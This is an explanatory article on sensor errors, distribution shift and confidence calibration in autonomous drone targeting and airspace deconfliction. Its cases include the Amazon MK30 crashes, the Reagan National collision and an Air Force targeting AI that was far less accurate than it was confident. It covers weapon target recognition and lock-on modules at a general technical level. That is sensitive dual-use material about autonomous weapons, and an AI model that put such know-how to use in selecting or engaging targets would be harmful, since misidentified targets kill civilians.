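# Sensor and data reliability in autonomous drone targeting and airspace management

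## How drones find targets and how aircraft are kept apart

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software does some of the work of a pilot or weapons operator, such as steering, recognising objects and, in some cases, choosing what to attack. Airspace management uses plans, rules and equipment to keep aircraft and in-flight weapons away from each other, a task practitioners call deconfliction. Both depend on knowing what an object is and where it is, which software works out from sensor readings, radio messages and stored records. When the software gets either wrong, a drone can strike a farm tractor instead of an armoured vehicle, two aircraft can collide, or an air defence crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft.

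Armed forces hand this work to software largely because there is so much of it. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. In a sworn declaration about the 2026 fighting with Iran, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said US forces had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*.

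### From sensor data to strike

US doctrine divides an attack on a short-notice target into six steps, which The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US Army's targeting manual, *ATP 3-60*, also covers them in an appendix. "Fix" means to establish the target's location, and "target" means to choose what to attack and how. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. Target recognition software, which finds and labels objects of military interest, is used mainly in the early steps. CSIS divides target recognition into detection, classification and tracking.

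A drone approaching a truck can detect it in several ways. A daylight camera records the light the truck reflects, an infrared camera records its heat, and a radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. Fog, rain and snow degrade the images from both kinds of camera, so some drones carry several sensors and combine their data into one picture, a technique called sensor fusion.

The next step is detection, in which the software searches each video frame for patches that might hold an object and draws a box around each. It usually relies on a convolutional neural network, a program that slides small filters across an image to pick out edges and textures, then combines them into larger shapes. During training, the network adjusts its filters using thousands of pictures that people have labelled, so engineers don't have to specify what a truck looks like.

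The software then gives each box a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.87". This step is called classification, and the list of possible labels is short. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap that CSIS examined, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. That list has no label for an ambulance or a school bus, so the software must either ignore one or give it another label. In *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly describe the usual next step in general terms. The drone compares its score with a preset threshold and locks on if the score is higher.

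A single video frame shows where a truck is but not where it is going. Tracking software links the box around the truck in one frame to the box in the next, estimates the truck's speed and direction, and predicts its next position. The result is a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. If the truck drives behind some trees, the software continues the track using only predictions, and it may mistake a different vehicle on the far side for the truck.

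Selection is the decision about which object to attack. In the Ukrainian practice that CSIS describes, the pilot makes this decision, confirming the target on video before handing control to the software. With a module from the company The Fourth Law, which costs roughly $50 to $100, the pilot flips one switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then follows the target, another flies the drone, and a separate neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. A rival system, VGI-9, can also hold altitude, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area, where radio noise has cut the pilot's link. After lock-on, the drone dives without further input, though the pilot can still adjust its path if the link is working.

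The final step is assessment: someone, or some program, looks at what the strike did.

Software can perform each of these steps. In Ukraine, it had taken over much of the recognition and the final approach by the time of the CSIS interviews. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Those figures come from interviews, not controlled trials, and they measure how often drones reached what the pilot had picked, not whether the pilot had picked correctly.

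The pilot's choice may itself depend on software used earlier in the process. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer from a group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional suspect whose phone enters a watched area. A program rates the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy army at seven out of ten, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence before passing the case on. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a real demonstration in which 20 people using the US Army's Maven Smart System did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. That decision is a weaker safeguard if the human has only the software's summary to go on. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026)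 reports, from documents that Bloomberg obtained, that the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger part in designating targets.

### Following a choice or making one

Many of the drones that the press calls AI drones only track a target that a person has already chosen. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes machine vision as image recognition that lets a drone store a picture of a target and stay locked on it, even when the target moves. The drone can still lose the lock or drift on to something nearby.

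The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, bases its definitions on this difference. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can watch and stop it. A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a given model, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of that model within ten kilometres is choosing its own targets.

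With real weapons, the distinction between targets selected by an operator and targets selected by the weapon is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* considers a swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm should hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the group. The operator selected a specific target, but the data behind that choice is now out of date.

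Hardware alone does not determine whether a drone counts as autonomous. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emissions and attacks their source unaided. Drones might now choose among a wider range of targets. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, uses AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, but CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The V2U reports are the better guide to where the technology is heading, though they come from one side in the war.

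### Keeping aircraft apart

Aircraft need information about each other to stay apart, and airspace managers provide it in layers so that one layer can catch what another misses.

Before take-off, a drone operator files a flight intent, which describes the block of air the drone will occupy and when. A traffic management service compares it with other operators' plans. Two plans conflict only if they overlap on the map, in height and in time, so separating them in any one of the three removes the conflict. Military staffs separate flights the same way, using corridors, height bands and time slots, and must also allow for artillery shells and missiles passing through.

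Aircraft don't always follow their planned routes and times, because wind can delay a drone or a pilot can stray. Separation in flight means continuously keeping a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers using radar commonly keep airliners at least three or five nautical miles apart horizontally, or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two tracks converge, the controller tells one pilot to turn or climb. Small drones are too numerous and fly too low for people to direct each one by voice, so software is taking over this work.

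If separation fails, aircraft can still avoid a collision by manoeuvring at the last moment. The time they have is roughly the distance between them divided by the speed at which they are closing. A drone and a helicopter 2,000 metres apart and closing at 100 metres per second have 20 seconds, and an error of a few hundred metres in position uses up several of them. On an airliner, a collision-avoidance computer runs a more elaborate version of this calculation and issues an instruction to climb or descend. A drone with a "detect and avoid" system must detect the other aircraft, estimate its path and manoeuvre, possibly with no pilot in contact.

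An authority may temporarily close airspace around a wildfire, a police operation or a missile launch after drones have already taken off. The notice then has to pass through a data service and the operator's software to reach the aircraft. If any of these links is slow or broken, the drone keeps flying by an outdated map. *No Blind Spots*, Smith's trade-press account of a panel on low-altitude flying, describes a system in Virginia that takes alerts from emergency dispatchers, removes identifying details and sends them to drone pilots while an incident is under way.

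### What aircraft report about themselves

Cooperative aircraft broadcast or report their own identity and position. Non-cooperative aircraft do not, because their owners are hiding, their radio has failed, or they never had one. Detecting them requires radar, cameras, microphones or receivers that pick up control signals. Smith quotes NASA engineer Jay Ely, who said that at low altitude "we don't really have a good way to know what's in our airspace."

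Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a military system for identifying friendly aircraft by radio. A ground station, ship or fighter sends a coded challenge, and a transponder (a radio that answers automatically) aboard the other aircraft sends back a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. IFF cannot confirm that an aircraft is hostile, because one that doesn't reply may be civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed or holds the wrong codes.

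An aircraft using Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) works out its position, usually from satellite navigation. It broadcasts that position about once a second, along with its identity, altitude and velocity, without waiting to be queried. Receivers depend on the position calculated by the aircraft's own equipment, which can be wrong. Ely told the panel that ADS-B "doesn't work on drones" at scale, because of limits on power and radio spectrum. The legal database Counsel Stack lists a prohibition on ADS-B Out as section 89.125 of the US drone rules.

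Small drones in the United States use Remote ID instead. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, requires a standard Remote ID drone to broadcast its serial number or a temporary session number, its location, altitude and velocity, the location and altitude of its control station, its emergency status, and the time. According to the text of the rule on the website CustomsMobile, the reported horizontal position must be within 100 feet of the true position with 95 percent probability, so a compliant drone's position may be off by more than that one time in twenty. Most phones within range can read the message, but only the FAA and security agencies it authorises can match the number to a registered owner, according to the law firm Rupprecht Law. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) dropped a proposed requirement to report over the internet, so the system can't detect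 a drone that is out of range of every receiver, even if its owner follows the rules.

Mary Carol Chruscicki, who helps run a drone test site in New York, told the same panel that these reports let officials set aside known flights and look harder at the rest, even though Remote ID does not yet guarantee a trusted identity. This is a sensible way to sort flights, but it also means that a harmless drone with a dead transmitter will draw extra scrutiny.

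### Counting a detector's mistakes

Any system that searches for objects, such as tanks in a video or drones on a radar screen, can make two kinds of error. It can report something that is not there, which is called a false alarm, or fail to report something that is, which is called a missed detection. For example, if a drone's software searches for tanks among 1,000 vehicles, 100 of which are tanks, it could raise a false alarm on any of the other 900 and miss any of the 100.

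| | Actually a tank | Not a tank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports a tank | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Software reports no tank | 20 | 870 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real tanks that the software found, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of its tank reports that were right, here 80 out of 110, or about 73 percent. The software gave the right answer for 950 of the 1,000 vehicles, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, even though more than a quarter of the vehicles it reported as tanks were something else.

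Precision also depends on how common tanks are where the drone flies. In an area with only 10 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the same software with the same error rates would find 8 of the tanks and raise 33 false alarms among the other 990 vehicles. Its precision would drop to 8 out of 41, or under 20 percent.

Operators can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold on the confidence score. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms but more missed tanks. The right setting depends on the job. A weapon's false alarm may kill a civilian, whereas a collision-avoidance system's false alarm often causes a needless swerve, and the greater danger is a missed detection, which can be fatal. Even the definition of an error can depend on the job. Smith reports a NASA test in which birds filled the radar returns, which would be clutter to someone looking for drones but data to a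 wildlife manager.

A confidence score is the number a model attaches to its answer. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance of being right. If 90 of 100 reports with that score are correct, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are, it is overconfident, and an operator who reads the score as a probability will trust it too much.

### Four ways the data can fail

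In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems need complete, relevant and accurate data that are consistent with the data used to develop and test them. Such data are not reliably available in war. The Pentagon's directive also lists malfunctions, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure. For both targeting and airspace management, the faults fall into four kinds.

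- **Wrong measurement.** The sensor's reading does not match the world, though nobody has interfered with it. Ice covers a lens, or an altimeter drifts by 40 metres.
- **Unfamiliar conditions.** The reading is accurate, but the software never learned to interpret anything like it. A model trained on summer photographs meets tanks under snow. Engineers call such a gap between training data and data in use a distribution shift.
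- **Conflicting records.** Two sources disagree about one object, or one of them is out of date. A flight plan puts a drone at 60 metres while radar puts it at 120, or two radars turn a single aircraft into two tracks.
- **Deliberate falsification.** An adversary makes the data false, with an inflatable tank, a counterfeit satellite signal or a borrowed identity number.

More than one of these causes can produce the same error. A drone that appears 300 metres from its true position may have a faulty receiver, be using an old database entry, or be receiving false coordinates from an enemy transmitter. Each cause needs a different fix. Averaging many readings reduces random error in a receiver, but it does not correct for a transmitter that shifts every reading by the same 300 metres.

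## When the sensor itself is wrong

A sensor error is a difference between the value a sensor reports and the true value. If a drone is hovering at 60 metres while its altimeter reads zero, any program that relies on the altimeter will behave as though the drone were on the ground. Better recognition software wouldn't help. Sensor error differs from distribution shift, in which the measurement is correct but the model misinterprets it.

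Engineers can usually tell a sensor fault from a software fault by comparing the sensor's reading with something they have measured another way, such as a surveyed marker on the ground. If the two agree, the sensor is working and the trouble lies in the software that interprets its readings. The distinction matters for the repair, since more training images will not correct a camera that is mounted crooked. Ice on a lens can cause both kinds of fault, because it blurs the image and the blur may be unlike anything in the training set.

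Most modern sensors contain software that converts raw light or echoes into a measurement, such as a height in metres. A bug in that software makes the measurement wrong, just as a cracked lens would, so it counts as a sensor error even if the hardware works properly.

### Noise, bias, dropout and misalignment

Noise is random scatter from one reading to the next. If a single reading is typically off by σ metres, the average of n independent readings is typically off by σ/√n, so averaging 100 readings shrinks a 3-metre error to 0.3 metres. But an altimeter that gives ten readings a second needs ten seconds to collect 100, and in that time a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres.

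Bias is an error that stays the same, or drifts slowly, across many readings. For a sensor with a bias of b metres, the typical error of the average of n readings is √(b² + σ²/n). If the same altimeter has a 10-metre bias, averaging 100 readings reduces its typical error only from 10.4 metres to 10.0. Bias is also harder to notice than noise, because the readings agree with one another.

Altimeter bias contributed to the collision of a US Army helicopter with an airliner near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The helicopter's barometric altimeter, which calculates height from air pressure, was subject to errors that the Army knew about but never mentioned in its pilot manuals, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed the Army's failure to tell pilots about these errors among the probable causes,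 because it led the crew to fly above the route's height limit. The helicopter's radio altimeter, which times radio waves reflected from the surface and is more accurate at low level, was correctly reading 278 feet.

Dropout means readings stop arriving. Some software responds by slowing the drone or making it climb, but some keeps using the last value. If a drone is descending at 3 metres per second and its altitude reading freezes for four seconds, it ends up 12 metres lower than the altitude its software is using. Satellite navigation is prone to dropout because the signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out. The NTSB is examining whether Army jamming contributed to the crash of a medical flight in New Mexico in May 2026, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash*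 (2026).

A sensor is misaligned when its direction, position or clock differs from what the software assumes. A camera pointing one degree left of its assumed direction misplaces an object 1,000 metres away by about 17 metres. If a drone flies at 25 metres per second and its pictures arrive 0.2 seconds late, it misplaces everything in them by 5 metres.

Each kind of sensor has its own versions of these errors. The table includes lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, much as radar does with radio waves.

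| Sensor | Noise | Bias | Dropout | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Grain in dim light | Poor lens calibration shifts objects near the edge of the picture | Glare whites out the image | A bent mount tilts the view |
| Infrared camera | Flicker between pixels | A warm housing makes everything read hotter | The image freezes briefly while the camera recalibrates | The heat image sits to one side of the daylight image |
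| Radar | Echoes strengthen and fade as an aircraft turns | A delay in the electronics adds the same distance to every range | A hill blocks the beam | The antenna's north mark is a degree out |
| Lidar | Scatter of a few centimetres | A timing offset lengthens every distance | A dark, wet surface reflects too little light | A tilted unit measures a slanting line as height |
| Satellite navigation | Position jitters by a metre or more | Signals bounce off a building and arrive late | Trees or jamming block the signal | Software ignores the gap between antenna and camera |

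### From the drone's position to the target's

Target location error is the distance between the coordinates a system reports for a target and the target's actual position. A drone calculates those coordinates from its own position, the direction its camera is pointing, and the distance to the target along that line. An error in any of the three carries over into the calculated coordinates.

Suppose a drone is observing a truck 2,000 metres away. Its satellite receiver is off by 5 metres, its laser rangefinder by 2 metres, and its compass heading by one degree, which amounts to 35 metres at that distance. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, √(5² + 2² + 35²), or about 35 metres. Almost all of that comes from the heading, so a more expensive satellite receiver would barely improve the result.

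Small drones often have no rangefinder, but the horizontal distance to a target can be estimated by dividing the drone's height by the tangent of the camera's angle below the horizon. At a height of 100 metres, with the camera angled 10 degrees below the horizon, the target is 567 metres away over flat ground. If the altimeter wrongly reads 110 metres, the calculation gives 624 metres, an error of 57 metres. With the camera angled down at 45 degrees, the same altimeter error would shift the estimate by only 10 metres.

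How much a position error matters depends on who uses the coordinates. The lock-on modules that CSIS examined in Ukraine follow an object in the drone's own video, so the drone can have a badly wrong map position and still hit what the pilot picked. Even a drone that flies to stored coordinates may reach its target despite a constant bias. If its receiver reports positions 20 metres too far east, it records a truck's position with that error, and the same error brings it back to the truck on a second pass. But an artillery crew or a second drone with an accurate receiver would strike 20 metres east of the truck if it used those coordinates.

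Errors in range can be much larger. A laser rangefinder aimed at that truck 2,000 metres away may detect a reflection from a dust cloud 300 metres ahead of the drone, which puts the coordinates 1,700 metres short. Stray reflections like this are also the most likely explanation for the best-documented sensor failure in civil drones.

### The Amazon drones that shut down in mid-air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six propellers, takes off vertically and cruises like an aeroplane at about 67 miles an hour, with no pilot steering it. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December 2024, one dropped a package at a dummy house on Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to land. It was about 217 feet (66 metres) up when it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same from 183 feet. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that Claims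 Journal ran as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

Amazon delivery drones crashed because of false lidar readings, according to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed. The software took the readings to mean that the drones had landed, so it stopped the propellers. The agency told the New York Post that the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down", a statement quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground*. The fault was in the altitude reading, since stopping the propellers is the right response to a real landing, when someone may be about to walk up to the drone.

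RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record WPR25LA063, gives the official probable cause of the power loss as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The stated cause does not include a broken part. According to Bloomberg, the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain. DroneDJ describes the change as an increase in the sensor's sensitivity.

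Amazon declined to tell Bloomberg how its altitude sensing works, but the physics of lidar suggests how rain could produce such a reading. Light takes about 440 billionths of a second to travel 66 metres down and back, while an echo from a raindrop one metre below the sensor returns after about 7 billionths. The lidar's software has to identify the echo from the ground, and one common method is to ignore any echo fainter than a set level. Lowering that level helps the lidar detect dark or wet asphalt, but the software may then mistake a raindrop for the ground.

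It is not clear that any rain fell. Bloomberg blamed light rain in a January 2025 report, quoted by GeekWire, that also credits Amazon with discovering the software fault. It blamed rain again in a later article that drew on the NTSB documents. But the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. RecallCheck's copy of the record gives the weather only as visual meteorological conditions, meaning that pilots could see well enough to fly by sight, which is possible in light rain. The final report probably deserves more weight than press accounts of earlier documents, though if its finding rests on a weather station, the station could have missed a brief shower.

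Both accounts attribute the false altitude to the software update. If it was raining, the crashes exposed a weakness in a common kind of weather, and finding such weaknesses is part of a test range's purpose. Crashes in dry weather would be more worrying, because they would mean the update could bring down a drone even without rain. In either case, the update was installed on two aircraft before anyone found the fault, which is a reason to retest a drone whenever its software changes.

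The previous model, the MK27, checked its landings by touch as well as by lidar. Two metal prongs on its underside, called squat switches, pushed in when it reached the ground, and the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, although engineers often remove parts to save cost and weight. One of its sources pointed to a change in how the drones deliver packages. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet. In normal operation, the MK30 touches the ground only at Amazon's base, according to ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025).

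Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used multiple sensor inputs to stop a stray lidar reading from causing an accident. She also said the MK30 was safer than its predecessors and met the FAA's requirements.

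Under the MK27's rule, the two switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading in mid-air, and the propellers would have kept turning. Nobody has tested that rule with the faulty update, so Amazon is right that the outcome is not certain. But Amazon's own remedy was to check the lidar against other inputs, a check the switches used to provide.

Amazon stopped all its drone deliveries on 17 January 2025 because, it said, flights around Phoenix, Arizona, had shown that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor. Amazon wrote that this could have given the drone a wrong altitude in "extremely rare cases" but had never caused a safety event in service. It said the December crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. Amazon did not name the sensor, but if it was the lidar, dust grains could cause false readings in the same way as raindrops. The FAA told FLYING, as reported in *Amazon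 Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, that on 12 March it had approved a test plan to validate software updates, including changes to altitude sensing. Deliveries resumed within about three weeks.

Amazon expected more dust in Phoenix than elsewhere and says it designed the drone for dusty conditions, but it still needed real flights there to learn how dust affected the readings.

### Redundancy and common-cause failure

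Redundancy means fitting more sensors than the job needs, so that the aircraft can survive the loss of one. If two altimeters disagree, software can detect the mismatch but can't determine which is wrong unless there is a third, which allows a majority vote.

Suppose each of three sensors gives a false reading on one flight in 1,000, and that the failures are independent, meaning one sensor's failure does not make another's more likely. A majority vote among them is wrong only if at least two fail on the same flight. Each pair fails together on one flight in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), and there are three pairs, so the vote fails on about 3 flights in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor.

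A common-cause failure is one event that disables several sensors at once. If each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, and 5 percent of those failures strike all three sensors together, common-cause failures occur on 50 flights in a million. Voting cannot catch them because all the sensors agree. Independent failures add nearly 3 more flights per million, for a total of about 53, which is about 18 times the failure rate that the first calculation gave.

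| Arrangement | Failures per million flights, all independent | Failures per million flights, 5% common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two of three must agree | 3 | 53 |
| Three of five must agree | 0.01 | 50 |

Adding sensors soon brings little benefit because most of the remaining risk comes from failures with a common cause. Going from three sensors to five makes independent failures about 300 times less likely to defeat the vote, but barely changes the total failure rate. With three sensors, common causes remain the main danger unless they make up less than about 0.3 percent of sensor failures.

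The 5 percent is only an illustration, and the real share depends on the conditions the drone flies in. Three identical lidars under one fuselage scan through the same air. Their failures may be almost independent on a clear day, but in a dust cloud they could fail together nearly every time. An engineer who estimated the share from clear-weather flights would trust the vote far too much.

Shared parts cause the same trouble. Amazon says its engineers looked for and eliminated cases where a single power source supplied both a component and its backup. Shared software is harder to eliminate because an update usually goes to every copy. If the December shutdowns had been independent, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per flight, the chance of both drones shutting down would have been about one in a million. Two such failures four minutes apart are strong evidence of a common cause, even without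 an investigation. Likewise, if an army sends ten identical drones at one target to be sure of hitting it, one bad update can make all ten miss.

Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together. Rain can cause false lidar readings but has no obvious effect on a metal prong. However, two of the MK27's three votes came from the same kind of switch, so its arrangement was not fully diverse. If grit had jammed both prongs in the pushed-in position, they would have outvoted a lidar that was working correctly.

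The voting rule must balance the risk of stopping the propellers in mid-air against the risk of leaving them spinning on the ground. If all three sensors had to agree before the propellers stopped, and their failures were independent, a false shutdown in mid-air would happen on about one flight in a billion. But any single sensor failure on the ground would leave the propellers spinning, on about 3 flights in 1,000. The best rule depends on whether a falling drone or a spinning propeller is more dangerous, which may differ between a fenced test range and a customer's garden.

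Two drones can also fail together because they share a map. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The account in NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial site that republishes the agency's records, suggests a possible explanation. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, after that morning's scan at about 6:58. The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane reached about 197 feet.

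The NTSB's record gives no cause. The crane operator estimated that the drones hit at 150 to 165 feet, well below the planned height, which could reflect an altitude error or a poor guess from the ground. An out-of-date map could explain much of the accident without any sensor error. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes indicated "a systemic problem". The November 2026 crash of an Amazon drone into power lines and a garage near Detroit also has no published cause. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that the FAA is investigating it.

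A sensor can provide an independent check on a map. NTSB Reports (2026) describes another accident, in which a cargo drone called the Pelican Cargo hit a tree with its wing while descending and lost control. The NTSB blamed an inaccurate obstacle height in the mission plan. The planners had also missed a tree about 15 feet taller than those around it. The drone carried no lidar or similar sensor, which the agency said could have detected the tree and aborted the landing. Dust might sometimes cause such a lidar to abort a safe landing, but an unnecessary second approach is a much less serious mistake than cutting the engines at 217 feet.

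## When the battlefield differs from the training data

Even when a drone's camera works perfectly, its software can mislabel a truck that looks different from the trucks in its training pictures. This mismatch, called distribution shift, is hard to avoid in war because armies have few pictures of their opponents' newest equipment and none of how the front line will look next winter. In a report for the UN, Holland Michel warned that there would "always be more variability" on the battlefield than in the limited data used to develop a system, as quoted in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*.

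The same article describes an October 2020 presentation in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that a targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. But the video marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. A mistake like this could come from distribution shift or from a model that was weak to begin with. Determining which requires comparing the mistake with the model's results on data similar to its training data.

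### What can change between training and use

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) classifies shifts by which of four probabilities changes. For a picture x with correct label y, p(x) describes how often each kind of picture turns up, and p(y) how common each kind of object is. The conditional probability p(y|x) is the chance that label y is correct for picture x, and p(x|y) describes what objects with label y look like.

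In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a model learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs taken at a shallow angle, and in January the drone sees snow-covered tanks from directly above. The correct label for any given picture has not changed, but pictures that were rare in training are now common. Hodge and colleagues list causes including heavier rain or fog than the designers planned for, a blurred camera, and training data that leave out situations too dangerous or expensive to record.

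In a label shift, the share of each class of object, p(y), changes, but the way each class looks, p(x|y), stays the same. An army might test its software on a range where half the vehicles are targets, then send the drone over a town where nearly every vehicle is civilian. Tanks and buses look the same in both places, but tanks make up a much smaller share of the vehicles in the town. The appearance of a kind of object that was missing from the training data also counts as a label shift in this scheme, because that object's share of the data rises from zero.

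In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes but p(x) stays the same. Suppose an army starts moving its rocket crews in white delivery vans. The streets and vans look the same as they did last month, but "civilian vehicle" is now the wrong label for some of the vans.

Each shift needs a different fix. New winter photographs would help with the snow-covered tanks but not with the delivery vans, which need new labels and probably information that isn't in the picture, such as where a van has been. A campaign can produce all three shifts at once if an army moves into a city in winter and its opponent begins using civilian vehicles.

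### Few targets among many civilian objects

Precision falls when targets are rare, as the earlier count of tanks showed, so label shift can sharply reduce it even if the detector recognises objects as well as before. The table shows the results for a detector with 95 percent recall and a 2 percent false-alarm rate (it reports 2 percent of non-targets as targets) that examines 20,000 objects in each of two places.

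| | Half the objects are targets | One object in 200 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10,000 | 100 |
| Other objects | 10,000 | 19,900 |
| Targets found | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 200 | 398 |
| Precision | 9,500 / 9,700 = 98% | 95 / 493 = 19% |

If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of objects that are targets, precision is rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). At the second location, the detector raises about four false alarms for every target it finds. Restoring 98 percent precision there without losing recall would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.01 percent. The same formula applies to an airport radar that searches for drones among thousands of birds.

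A manufacturer that reports only recall and the false-alarm rate would publish the same figures for both places. A buyer also needs to know the share of targets in the test data and how it compares with the share where the drone will fly.

The same shift distorts confidence scores. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated in a place where half the objects are targets, and it gives one vehicle a score of 0.9. The odds that this vehicle is a target are 9 to 1. Where only one object in 200 is a target, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 1/199, which gives 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4 percent. The model still gives the same picture a score of 0.9, which is now more than 20 times too high.

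Engineers can correct the scores with the same formula if they know the new share of targets and the objects still look as they did in training. But armies often have only a rough idea of how many enemy vehicles are in a town, and the enemy has good reason to make its vehicles look different.

### The Air Force test disclosed in 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which had a view from almost directly overhead. The program did well under ideal conditions but was right only about 25 percent of the time on the new data, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90%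 Success Rate*.

The 90 percent in the headline is the program's confidence, not its measured accuracy. Simpson said the program was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" when it was right about 25 percent of the time. The article gives no accuracy figure for the oblique view, so these numbers don't show a fall in accuracy from 90 percent to 25 percent.

The gap between confidence and accuracy worried Simpson more than the low accuracy did. An operator who trusted the program's confidence scores would expect one mistake in every ten reports and would get seven or eight. Setting a minimum score might not have filtered out the mistakes. If most answers scored near 90 percent, a drone set to lock on at 80 percent would have accepted most of the wrong ones.

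Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that a program becomes brittle when too much of its training data comes from one vantage point. This explanation is reasonable, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. Simpson's figures were also rough spoken estimates. The case is useful mainly because later experiments with published data, which changed one factor at a time, have found the same pattern.

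### How confidence can rise as accuracy falls

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. The standard formula, called softmax, gives label k the share

e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K)),

where s_k is the raw score for label k and K is the number of labels. Only the differences between the raw scores affect the result.

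The Ukrainian ZIR kit has eight labels, none of them for an ambulance. An ambulance would fit none of these labels well, but it looks more like a truck than like a tank or an infantryman. If a softmax classifier with the same labels gave "truck" a raw score 5 points above each of the other seven, it would report a truck with 1 / (1 + 7e^(−5)), or about 95 percent, confidence. Softmax compares the labels only with each other, so a poor match can get a high share if every other match is worse. Many detectors instead score each label separately, so all the scores can be low, but an ambulance that strongly resembles a truck will still get a high "truck" score.

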